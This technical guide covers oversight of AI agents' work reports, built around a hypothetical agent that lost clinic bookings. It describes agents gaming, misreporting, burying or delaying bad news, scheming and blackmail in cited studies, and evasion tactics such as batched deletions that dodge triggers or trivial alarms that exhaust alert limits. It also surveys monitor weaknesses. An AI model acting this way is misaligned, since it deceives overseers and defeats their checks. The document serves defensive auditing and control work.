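For example, suppose an agent writes four reports in one day, when the overseer has already read 5, 10, 15 and 20 reports, and puts 10, 20, 20 and 30 words before the first adverse item. The covariance between reports read and words before the first adverse item is (75 + 0 + 0 + 75) / 4, or 37.5. This is positive because bad news appeared lower down as the overseer's workload grew. A real check would need far more than four reports.

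The fatigue measure must describe the reader's state before the agent wrote the report, since later tiredness can't have affected the text. The overnight agent writes while its overseer is asleep, so the order in which the overseer opens the reports the next morning is irrelevant. Better measures would be the canaries the overseer missed over the previous few days and anything the agent could see, such as the overseer's replies getting shorter.

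Even then, the covariance could be positive without the agent responding to the reader. Difficult jobs could both tire the overseer and change the style of the reports, or dense reports could themselves be tiring. To test whether the agent is responding to the reader, the team can hide the overseer's replies and reading times from it on randomly chosen days. If the style shifts just as much on those days, the agent is probably not reacting to those signals. If the style shifts only when the agent can see them, and more for adverse items than for neutral ones, the team has good evidence of strategic reporting in real work.

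## Setting reporting rules and designing the overseer's screen

An agent can time or bury bad news only if the team lets it choose when and how to report. The team can set rules that remove some of these choices, such as when a report goes out, and narrow others, such as what comes first. These rules are useful even when tests find no strategic reporting, because they also improve reports that lack detail. Each rule has a drawback, usually that it takes some of the overseer's time, and most leave the agent another way to time or bury bad news.

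### Deadlines that start in the log

American companies must disclose some bad news without waiting for their quarterly report. When a company goes bankrupt, loses its chief executive or finds that its earlier accounts are unreliable, it must disclose this on Form 8-K. The deadline for most of these events is four business days, according to *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

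WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a law firm's guide to the form, counts the first business day after the event as day one. A report on an event on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday is therefore due the following Thursday. The overnight agent could delete bookings early on Saturday, say nothing for more than five days and still be on time. The deadline also leaves room to pick a quiet moment, since the period allowed for any weekday event includes a Friday.

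Companies seem to use that leeway. *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?* examined 8-K filings from 2005 to 2013 and found that managers tended to report negative news after trading hours. *The Opportunistic Reporting of Material Events* (2013), a working paper on filings from 1996 to 2011, found that public companies were also more likely to delay negative news and to report it on the last day of the week. A deadline prevents this kind of timing only if the reader's attention stays about the same throughout the period allowed. The booking team's overseer reads far less closely on some days than on others, so four business days would be far too long, while thirty minutes would give the agent almost no choice about when to report.

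For companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. A company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), so these deadlines bind only companies that have signed it.

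Under the code, the time limit for reporting starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It is hard to tell when an agent became aware of a problem, because it may not have understood an error message. The log gives a firmer starting point, which in this case is 02:10, when the deletion appears. If the agent has sent nothing by 02:40, the software can send a bare notice itself. This works only for events that stand out in the log. If a script replaces a patient's phone number with a plausible wrong one, the time limit can't start until a later check finds the error.

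A short deadline forces the agent to report before it knows everything. At 02:20 it would have had to announce that 214 bookings were gone, although it was about to restore most of them. The code of practice allows an incomplete first report if the company records what it doesn't yet know. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A booking team could use the same sequence with minutes in place of weeks. The team should be more careful about copying another provision that lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one. The original deadline still applies, but an agent with the same permission could put a serious loss inside a report that the overseer thinks they have already read.

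An agent could also avoid setting off the deadline. If the trigger is the deletion of more than 100 bookings, a script won't set it off if it deletes them in batches of 50 or marks them as cancelled instead. Many ordinary scripts work in batches, so this could happen without the agent intending to hide anything. Counting the bookings before and after the whole job is harder to evade than watching for one large deletion.

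A prompt report also doesn't help if it arrives while everyone is asleep. The team has to decide which losses justify waking someone, based on how much time is left to prevent the harm. For the missing bookings, the software might phone whoever is on call and stop the agent from running similar scripts until that person replies.

### Waiting for a receptive moment

Fixed deadlines ignore whether the reader is ready to listen. A person who gets too many unneeded messages may start to ignore the important ones, and this is the best argument for letting an agent choose its moment. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, modelled an AI adviser that decides before each of a person's decisions whether to speak or stay silent. The person follows advice with a probability called engagement, which changes after each message:

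after unneeded advice, new engagement = engagement × (1 − *η*)

after advice that prevents a mistake, new engagement = engagement + *η* × (1 − engagement)

Here *η* sets how quickly the person's attitude changes. When *η* is 0.3, three unneeded messages cut engagement from 100% to 34%, and one useful message then raises it to 54%.

The simulated person was always right without help in familiar situations, but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Over 100 decisions, the person was right 77% of the time with an adviser that never spoke and 85% with one that always spoke. An adviser that planned when to stay silent raised this to 91%, mostly by keeping quiet in familiar situations so that the person would still listen in unfamiliar ones.

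This is weaker support for delaying bad news than it may look. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people, and they assumed that the advice is always correct and the adviser wants only to help the person decide well. Silence was worthwhile only because the person didn't need the advice. When they lowered the person's unaided accuracy in familiar situations to 80%, the best policy was to speak every time. An overseer has almost no chance of guessing that 34 bookings are missing, so the same reasoning favours reporting the loss at once and keeping quiet about the compressed log files.

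An agent that waits for a receptive moment needs to estimate how attentive the overseer is, and it could use that estimate to report bad news when the overseer is distracted. The team can get most of the benefit of good timing by letting the software choose when to send each report. If a job's log shows no loss, the software holds the report until 8 a.m. on the next working day and sends it in a single digest with the others. It sends all other reports immediately. The overseer gets fewer interruptions, and the agent doesn't need access to the overseer's calendar. But if the software fails to recognise a loss, the report of that loss will wait for the digest.

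### Putting the loss first

A report that arrives on time can still have its bad news on the last line. American securities law regulates the prominence of profit figures. Companies often publish an adjusted profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual, alongside the official figure calculated under accounting standards. The rule, which Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)* reproduces, requires them to give the official figure "equal or greater prominence".

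"Prominence" is vague and so hard to enforce, so the regulator's staff have published examples of what they object to. Deloitte's *Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence* collects them. Most apply to an agent's reports if the team treats the number of lost bookings as the official figure and the share recovered (180 of 214, or 84%) as the adjusted one.

| What the regulator's staff object to | Equivalent for the overnight agent |
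|---|---|
| Putting the adjusted figure before the official one, or in the headline | "84% of affected bookings recovered" comes before "34 bookings lost" |
| Using bold or larger type for the adjusted figure | The recovery has a heading and the loss is in plain text |
| Calling the adjusted result "exceptional" without describing the official one as prominently | "Successful recovery", with no such description of the loss |
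| Drawing a chart of the adjusted figure only | A chart of restored bookings but none of missing ones |
| Discussing the adjusted figure at greater length | Three sentences on the recovery and four words on the loss |

The staff also want companies to begin with the official figure when they explain how the two figures relate. For the agent, that would mean starting with the 34 lost bookings, then explaining that it deleted 214 and restored 180.

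The rule depends on accounting standards that define the official figure. An agent's work has no such standard, so the team must choose the figures that matter before the job starts. Otherwise, the agent can choose flattering ones. Enforcement has also been slow. The rules on adjusted figures date from 2003, but the first action over prominence came in December 2018, when the alarm company ADT settled for $100,000, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Deloitte notes that the regulator still sends companies comments on the subject. A booking team, by contrast, can use software to check the order and typeface of every report before it is sent.

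A fixed template goes further because the agent no longer chooses the order. In November 2025, the European Commission published a form for AI incidents with a set list of fields, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The overnight agent's template might list losses first, then instructions it didn't follow, then unfinished or unchecked work, and finally results. To bury the loss, the agent would have to put it in the wrong field, which software can detect more easily than wrong emphasis in a paragraph.

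However, an overseer may stop looking at a template's first field if it reads "none" in 75 reports out of 80. An agent could also fill the field with trivial losses and put the serious one last. To prevent that, the software can sort the entries by whether the damage is permanent and how many people it affects, show the top three, and give a count of the rest. Someone has to write and maintain the sorting rule, and it will sometimes put the wrong loss first, but the agent won't control the order.

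A report's length limit should be based on how much time the overseer has to read it. An overseer with twenty minutes for forty reports has 30 seconds for each, enough to read 120 words at 240 words a minute. That leaves no time to act on anything, so a limit of 60 words is more realistic. But a strict limit gives the agent a reason to leave out losses. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents hid fewer failures when their answer format had room for an explanation. The limit should therefore apply to the agent's account of its results, and the agent should get one additional line for every loss.

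Marking changes helps with text that repeats from report to report, such as the overnight agent's paragraph about backups. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories that update a model's risk report to include a changelog describing how and why the report changed. For an agent's report, the software can highlight the altered words, and the agent can explain why they changed. The highlights are useful only if they are rare. If the agent rewrites the paragraph every night, perhaps just for variety, the overseer will learn to ignore them. It is simpler to store the standing paragraph outside the report and let the agent propose edits to it.

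### Facts from the log beside the agent's account

A template sets where the loss appears in the report, but the agent still chooses what to write there. The screen can limit that control somewhat by having two columns, one that software fills from the log and one that the agent writes. If the software's column shows 34 missing bookings and the agent's column doesn't mention them, the overseer can see the omission without opening the log.

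A matching number isn't enough to verify a claim about an outcome, so the screen can show each such claim beside the action that verified it. For example, it might show beside "all tests pass" that the tests last ran at 01:50. The claim is true, but the overseer can see that this was twenty minutes before the deletion. If no action in the log tested the claim, the screen should show that too.

Simple rules can't match every claim to an action. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, rules such as looking for a named file or command settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others. The overseer's screen should label the claims that the rules can't settle as unchecked. Many claims, including true ones, will carry that label, and some overseers will find the screen untidy.

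The log also has limits: its entry for a deletion looks the same whether the script removed duplicate rows or patients' only bookings. To detect the most serious losses, the team needs software that checks the result as well as the commands. For instance, after every clean-up it could count the deleted bookings that have no surviving copy.

### Why a better display may not catch more errors

The evidence that such a screen works is limited, even though the idea appeals to common sense. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

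The first used an existing display, which listed the agent's steps with screenshots. In one session, the agent said it had added three items to a shopping cart. The cart held two, but the participant believed the agent. In another task, the agent had to work out the price of visiting an aquarium. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of the participants noticed.

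The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a tidy account of the steps can apparently reassure a reader who should be checking the result.

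For the last study, they built a display around the requirements and assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong.

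| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, in all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The rise from 73% to 77% is a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. With the new display, they felt surer about the errors they missed. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real benefit, but the study gives no sign that the new display helps people catch errors, which is where an overseer most needs help.

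The ticks may be part of the reason, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that seeing them might have raised confidence. The researchers placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A screen for the booking team should show a tick only when the log supports it. Even then, three well-supported ticks could make the overseer less careful about a fourth claim with no evidence. The team should judge the screen by how many planted errors overseers catch with it rather than by how much they like it, since those who like it best may be the ones it has falsely reassured.

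Some of what participants asked for would still be useful. They valued seeing the agent's assumptions, and one preferred the requirements list because it showed what the agent could not find. In the aquarium task, the user could have seen that the total depended on a guess if the screen had included the line "youth price: not found, estimated". An agent can hide a problem in a long list of assumptions as easily as in a long report, so the assumptions that most affect the result should come first.

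### A separate place for admissions

When a failure leaves no clear trace, such as an ignored instruction, layout and log entries won't reveal it. The overseer depends on the agent to admit it, and an agent whose training rewarded good-looking work has a reason not to. OpenAI's "confessions" method is meant to remove that reason. After its main answer, the model writes a second text about where it fell short. Training rewards this text independently of the answer, so a model that cheated to get a high score can admit it without lowering that score.

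Other researchers have trained agents to report their own misbehaviour while it is happening. They gave agents an ordinary task together with hidden instructions to do something harmful, and inserted a call to a tool named "report_scheming" beside each harmful step in the resulting sessions. They then trained the models on about 400 pairs of examples each. To see whether the habit carried over, they used 15 new settings and measured

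undetected attacks = chance that the harmful act succeeds × chance that nobody detects it if it does

This fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never called the tool when they had done nothing wrong, so the reports would add little to the overseer's reading. A separate AI monitor did worse than the trained agents overall, particularly when each harmful step looked normal on its own.

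The method has clear limits. Agents called the tool less often when the researchers rewrote the hidden instructions to make the harmful task look like routine compliance work. The monitor tended to fail in different cases from the tool, and using both was the most reliable defence. Giving an untrained agent the tool sometimes led to more harmful actions, possibly because the tool's description mentioned scheming. All three models are also well behind current ones.

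These experiments concerned deliberate harm, mostly done on instruction, whereas the overnight agent lost the bookings by accident. The training carried over to an agent that blackmailed an executive without being told to misbehave, but blackmail is still very different from a faulty script. Neither approach can make an agent admit something it never noticed.

If the team marks down every job with a confession, or uses confessions to choose which agent to replace, an agent that learns from those decisions has a reason to confess less. Confessions also belong on the same screen as the report, above the results. In a separate inbox that the overseer opens once a month, a full confession would be no better than the journal that nobody opened in Das and colleagues' experiment.

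### Whether a second reporter adds anything

A team could instead have another agent write its own report on the same job. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. If each fails to mention a loss with probability *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their failures, then

chance that both miss it = *q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose two reports each miss 20% of losses. If their failures are unrelated (*r* = 0), they both miss the same 4% of losses. With a correlation of 0.5, that overlap rises to 12%. If they always fail together, it is 20%, and the second report reveals no additional losses.

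There is reason to expect that a model checking an agent's report will share some of the agent's errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether actions in the log supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported, the model had accepted 37. The sample included only claims that simple rules couldn't settle, so the model would presumably do better on easier ones. But the checker was a Claude model, and most of the sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code. If models from one company make similar assumptions, one may accept another's unsupported claims. The study did not test that, and a model from another company might have accepted just as many.

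To make the second reporter more independent, the team can use a different company's model, give it the log but not the first agent's report, and keep the two from exchanging messages. The team should ask it what went wrong, because asking whether the job succeeded encourages it to summarize the successes. The team can then estimate *r* by planting losses and counting how often both reporters miss them.

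Two reports on every job would double the reading, so the overseer should see the second only where it disagrees with the first. However, this hides cases in which both reports make the same mistake. A count of missing bookings may therefore be more useful than a second report, because a good explanation can't change the count.

### Random reading and a budget for alarms

Someone also has to decide which reports the overseer reads. Reading the same share every day removes the advantage of filing bad news on a busy day. The software should draw the sample only after the agent has filed its reports, and the overseer shouldn't be able to replace an awkward report with a shorter one.

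The booking team's overseer can read 50 of the week's 80 reports, ten each working day. Under this rule, the overseer would read the same share of weekend and weeknight reports, which is 25 of the 40 in each group, or 62.5%. Only ten weekend reports fit into Monday's twenty minutes, so the other fifteen would have to wait until later in the week. That is too late for a patient with an appointment on Tuesday. The deadline therefore has to cover urgent losses, and random reading covers whatever the deadline's triggers miss. An occasional check at an unannounced hour of the weekend would also stop the agent from knowing for certain when nobody is looking, though somebody would have to give up free time to do it.

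Alerts can direct the overseer to the worst reports, but a rule that flags too much overloads the overseer again. Operators of refineries and chemical plants face this problem when one fault sets off dozens of alarms. Two widely used guides to managing alarms, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, recommend measuring and limiting the rate of alarms per operator. The booking team can set its own limit based on how much time the overseer has.

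Suppose that two of the forty weekend reports contain a serious loss and that checking a flagged report takes two minutes. In twenty minutes the overseer can check ten. The table compares three rules, assuming that the overseer picks ten reports at random when more than ten are flagged.

| Rule | Reports flagged | Time needed | Losses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 40 | 80 minutes | 0.5 |
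| Flag 95% of losses and 50% of clean reports | 20.9 | 42 minutes | 0.9 |
| Flag 80% of losses and 10% of clean reports | 5.4 | 11 minutes | 1.6 |

The last rule misses more losses than the others, but the overseer finds more losses with it because they have time to check every flag. They also have nine minutes left to read unflagged reports at random, which is the only way they would find the losses the rule missed.

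A limit on alarms can hide serious ones. If the software stops after ten, an agent could use up the limit on trivial problems before reporting a serious one. The software should rank the alarms before it cuts the list, and combine those with a common cause, so that 214 deletions by one script produce a single alarm. When serious alarms regularly exceed the limit, the team should run fewer jobs, because raising the limit would only move the unread reports to another list.

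### One report before and after the rules

Without any of these rules, the overnight agent might send this the following Friday at 18:30:

"I removed the duplicate bookings, all tests pass, and the bookings page loads twice as fast. Other notes: updated two libraries, compressed old log files, could not recover 34 genuine bookings, corrected the page footer."

With them, the report goes out at 02:40 on Saturday, thirty minutes after the deletion, and the software rings the person on call.

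| Field | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or damage | Software | 34 bookings missing at six clinics: 214 deleted at 02:10, 180 restored. |
| Needed from you | Agent | Ask the six clinics to check their own diaries and phone the patients. |
| Not known | Agent | The date of the earliest missing appointment. |
| Not checked | Software | No tests have run since the deletion. |
| Results | Agent | Removed the duplicate bookings. The bookings page loads twice as fast. |
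| Evidence for results | Software | All tests passed at 01:50. The log contains no measurement of page speed. |
| Changes since last report | Software | Paragraph on backups: "all clinics" is now "most clinics". |

The new report takes a little over twenty seconds to read. The libraries, log files and page footer have moved to a list that the overseer can open. The marked change may also explain why the agent couldn't restore the last 34 bookings, since the backup may not have covered those six clinics.

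The agent still writes three of the seven fields, and it could misuse them. It might ask the overseer to do something easy instead of phoning the clinics, or list the earliest appointment date as unknown when it could have looked it up. The person on call might also sleep through the phone ringing, so the software should ring the next team member if nobody has acknowledged the loss within fifteen minutes.

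## Auditing agents' reports against the record

Reporting rules take away only those of an agent's choices that the team thought of. To find out whether the agent still delays or buries bad news, someone has to compare its past reports with what happened.

### From the log to the first mention

An audit needs a log that the agent can't edit. The simplest protection is to store the log on a separate machine where the agent has no permission to write. Software can also make later changes detectable, as Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, do with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Each log entry gets a code that depends on the one before it:

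code of entry *i* = hash(code of entry *i* − 1, entry *i*)

If an agent altered the entry for the deleted bookings, that entry's code and all the later ones would no longer match. Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the middle of a real log, and their software detected the change. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could recompute every code, so the team should keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere. A hash chain also can't reveal an event the software never logged.

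The log should record whether each action succeeded. In Khan and Kumar K S's data, agents requested 3,548 edits, 40 of which never took effect. Khan and Kumar K S left the contents of files and commands out of their log because 16 of the 45 original sessions contained what looked like passwords or access keys. An auditor of the booking agent would need some of that content, since "deleted 214 rows" doesn't show whether the rows were duplicates or patients' only bookings.

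The auditor then lists the adverse items in the log before opening any reports. Someone who reads the reports first will tend to look for the problems they mention and accept the agent's view of how serious those were. It helps to have written criteria for adverse items, such as "data with no surviving copy" or "a test that failed and stayed failed". The auditor also lists some neutral items for comparison.

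For each item, the auditor searches all the agent's messages in order for the first one that would tell the overseer what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched in the other direction, from each claim to the log. This works for checking accuracy but misses items the agent never mentioned. The auditor should also decide beforehand whether a vague mention counts. For example, the measured delay could change by days depending on whether "restored 180 of 214 bookings" counts as reporting the loss.

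The last step is to record the reporting delay, the position of the item and the amount of bundled material. An invented audit of the overnight agent might produce this sheet:

| Item | Kind | Delay | Words before it | Other reports in the same hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to the wrong 12 patients | Adverse | 65 hours | 31 | 30 |
| Failed backup | Adverse | 41 hours | 40 | 24 |
| Wrong opening hours at three clinics | Adverse | 20 hours | 12 | 9 |
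| Disabled test | Adverse | 6 hours | 25 | 3 |
| Move of old bookings to the archive | Neutral | 10 hours | 14 | 4 |
| Library update | Neutral | 3 hours | 5 | 2 |
| New wording for reminders | Neutral | 2 hours | 8 | 0 |
| Rebuilt search index | Neutral | 1 hour | 0 | 1 |

The person judging the mentions shouldn't know which agents or days the team suspects. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested how a file of written rules affected four coding agents, and judged their messages from worksheets that hid which agent wrote each message and whether that agent had the file. The blinding was imperfect because 21 of the 687 messages mentioned the rules file. Dhuri also worked alone and so couldn't measure how often a second reader would have agreed.

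Dhuri's experience also shows that relying on a keyword search is risky. In the first pass, Dhuri checked only what such a search had flagged. Further passes showed that the search had found just 7 of the 28 messages in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action. An auditor who uses a keyword search to find the first mention of bad news could mistake a timely admission for an omission, so they should also read some of the reports that the search did not flag.

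### A permutation test

In the audit sheet, the agent took an average of 33 hours to report adverse items and 4 hours to report neutral ones, a difference of 29 hours. With only eight items, this difference could be due to chance. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

If the agent treats both kinds of item alike, the labels "adverse" and "neutral" have nothing to do with the delays, and shuffling them should often produce a difference as large as the real one. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight delays get the label "adverse". The auditor calculates the difference in averages for each and counts those of 29 hours or more. There are two:

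- The real arrangement (65, 41, 20 and 6 hours), with a difference of 29 hours.
- The arrangement that swaps the 6-hour delay for the 10-hour one, with a difference of 31 hours.

The probability of a difference this large by chance is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%. This counts only arrangements in which bad news is slower, which is reasonable if the auditor decided to test for that before seeing the data. Counting equally large differences in either direction gives 4/70, or 5.7%. With 20 items of each kind, there are about 138 billion arrangements, so software would use a random sample of 10,000 instead.

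An item that the agent never mentioned has no delay to measure, so the auditor can rank the items from fastest to slowest, put the unmentioned ones last, and shuffle the labels on the ranks. If the agent reported several items from one job together, the auditor should count them as one piece of evidence. The auditor should also shuffle labels only among similar jobs. Otherwise, if database work is both riskier and slower to report, the test will pick up the difference between jobs.

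A small probability shows that the agent reported bad news more slowly, but not why. The agent may have spent the time confirming the damage. Comparing periods of high and low attention helps to distinguish this from deliberate delay. Suppose the agent takes a median of 60 hours to report adverse items that arise on weeknights, when the overseer reads everything the next morning, but 2 hours to report those that arise at weekends, when the overseer reads less. It takes 2 hours to report neutral items in both periods. If confirming damage caused the delay, the agent should be slow to report adverse items at weekends too. The agent therefore appears to hold weeknight failures until the weekend, although the team would still have to check that those failures weren't harder to confirm.

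### How many reports to sample

Software can list some adverse items, such as missing bookings, for every job, and the auditor can then trace each one. Other failures, such as a misread instruction, leave no clear sign in the log. To find those, someone has to compare a whole session with its reports. This is too slow to do for every job, so the auditor takes a random sample.

If a share *p* of reports contain a buried adverse item, then

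chance that *n* random reports include at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of reports have the problem an audit is looking for, a sample of 149 reports has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% do, the same chance requires 299. When *p* is the share of reports with the problem, the required sample is about 3/*p*, or 150 and 300 in these cases. The booking team's agent files about 80 reports a week, so 149 reports is nearly two weeks' output.

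Rates this low are realistic. The research group Transluce, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection. Overselling means leading a reasonable user to believe the work is in a materially better state than the evidence supports. The study did not look for buried news, however. Its rules do not count any gap that the agent mentions in the same message, even briefly, so a report that mentions the lost bookings on its last line could pass.

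The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every buried item in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, a true rate of 2% is effectively 1.6%, and they need to sample 186 reports.

If the auditor finds nothing, the same approximation gives an upper limit on the true rate. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies it to a human review of 25 apparent false alarms by an AI judge, none of which turned out to be genuine. The true share could still be as high as about 12% (3/25). Similarly, 149 clean reports are consistent with a rate of up to about 2%.

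A sample large enough to find a problem may be too small to estimate its rate precisely. If 3 of the 149 reports contain a buried item, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%. A team would need far more reports to tell whether a new template has halved the rate.

### Sampling some reports more heavily

An auditor who expects more buried items in weekend or long reports can sample those reports at a higher rate. It also makes sense to sample more heavily where a missed item would do more harm. The auditor must then correct the overall estimate for the unequal sampling rates.

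Suppose there are 1,000 reports, half from weeknights and half from weekends. The auditor reads 50 weeknight reports and finds one buried item, then reads 150 weekend reports and finds nine. The raw rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%, which is too high because weekends make up three-quarters of the sample but only half of the reports. To correct it, the auditor weights each group by its true share:

0.5 × (1/50) + 0.5 × (9/150) = 4%

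This correction makes the overall estimate sensitive to single findings. Each weeknight finding stands for ten reports, so one more or one fewer would move the estimate by a full percentage point. The auditor also has to sample some reports from every group. If the auditor never samples short weeknight reports, no correction can show what is in them, and an agent that learned of the gap could put its bad news there.

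The auditor can also group reports by an AI judge's verdict. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within authorised limits, drew half of a 100-session sample from each of the judge's two verdicts, then weighted the results to match the full set. Khan and Kumar K S did a similar calculation with a set of automatic rules, which labelled 25.1% of code-editing episodes as ending without a check of the work. They inspected 30 episodes with each label. The "unchecked" label was right for 25 of its 30, and one of the 30 "checked" episodes had in fact gone unchecked. The corrected rate is

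0.251 × (25/30) + 0.749 × (1/30) = 23.4%

The samples were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%.

### Can an AI reader check everything?

An AI model has time to read every line of every report and log, but the reading takes computing power, so limited attention can be a problem for AI overseers as well as people. Developers already use AI readers in this way. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automatic system that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents that outside developers run on OpenAI's models. The system can also stop a conversation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* links OpenAI's safety monitoring to a 20% increase in computing overhead during development.

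A model can also read everything and still misjudge it. The model that accepted 37 unsupported claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check doubted only 7 supported ones. It agreed with the human reader on 56% of the 99 claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance (kappa = 0.185).

Errors that mostly favour the agent are a serious problem for an audit because they don't cancel out as the model reads more reports. So Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's overall result, that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and they regard that figure as a lower limit.

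The model they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small one from 2025, and a stronger model might do much better. But some larger models of that period also had trouble. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five models could tell false reports of success from true ones in customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given a full description of what the agent should have done. The models tended to take a long series of actions as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

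AI readers can be strict. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one human annotator identified 46 unsupported claims in AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all of them, and GPT-5.2 flagged all but one. GPT-5.2 also rejected 12 claims that another annotator had accepted.

The difference may lie in how widely the evidence is scattered. A search answer can be compared with its sources one claim at a time, whereas a judgement about an agent may depend on hundreds of actions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a particular file, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions over a long session. Transluce likewise found omissions hard to detect, because the judge had to check the whole transcript. An auditor should therefore give an AI reader one item from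 the log at a time and ask where the agent first mentioned it, instead of asking whether the reports are honest.

Even a good AI reader passes its findings to a person, whose attention is limited. Suppose the reader examines 1,000 reports, 20 of which contain a buried item. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 65 flags, only 16 of them real. Checking them all at two minutes each takes more than two hours. OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions. The AI reader's summary is also a report and can put a serious finding on the last line. The team should measure how carefully the overseer reads these summaries, as it does for the agent's summaries.

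The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of buried items, but the team can correct it if it knows how often the reader errs:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, that is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of what AI judges miss, argues that researchers should correct their results for a judge's error rates, not just report those rates. When problems are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the false alarm rate were really 6% rather than 5%, the same 65 flags would imply a true rate of about 0.7%.

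The team can measure the catch rate with canaries and the false alarm rate with clean reports checked by hand. A reader that does well on short reports may do badly on long ones, so the team should measure both rates separately for each group of reports. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a statistical method that allows for such differences.

### Checking the end state

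For some failures, the auditor can check the records the agent was supposed to change instead of interpreting the agent's words. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the reservation and confirms that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

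ThinkingBox, a test environment for agents, catches this by comparing the final database with the correct one. It ignores the order of the agent's steps, because several routes may lead to the right result. Comparing the whole database also reveals unwanted changes, such as an edit to another guest's booking. An AI judge handles only narrow questions about wording, such as whether the agent warned the guest that the hotel might not have a quiet room.

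Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models through 507 such tasks, 20 times each. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes, so neither its closing message nor its actions reliably showed whether it had finished the job. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. An auditor who confirms one good result therefore can't assume the next job of the same kind will succeed.

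The booking team can compare the list of bookings before and after each job. This is harder than in a test because patients book and cancel while the agent works, so the software must separate their changes from the agent's. The comparison also misses harm that leaves no lasting trace. If the agent deleted a booking and restored it six hours later, the final list would look correct even if a receptionist had given the slot to someone else in the meantime.

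A failed check doesn't prove that the agent knew its report was misleading. In Dhuri's study, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported 11 of 36 steps complete, with all tests passing, when it had passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The agent's own tests had passed, but it had read one line of the rules file strictly and added a requirement that the hidden tests didn't expect. Its messages stated that requirement, and Dhuri considers the strict reading defensible.

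### Linking claims to evidence

Khan and Kumar K S propose a record that keeps an agent's claims separate from proof. When the agent marks a task as done, the software labels it "claimed". The label changes to "verified" only if a check succeeded after the last edit and covered the changed files. Another edit changes the label back to "claimed". An auditor can then go straight to the unverified claims.

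In their data, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, and 186 of those (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion. All the sessions came from one developer's computer, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. An unchecked task may also have been done correctly.

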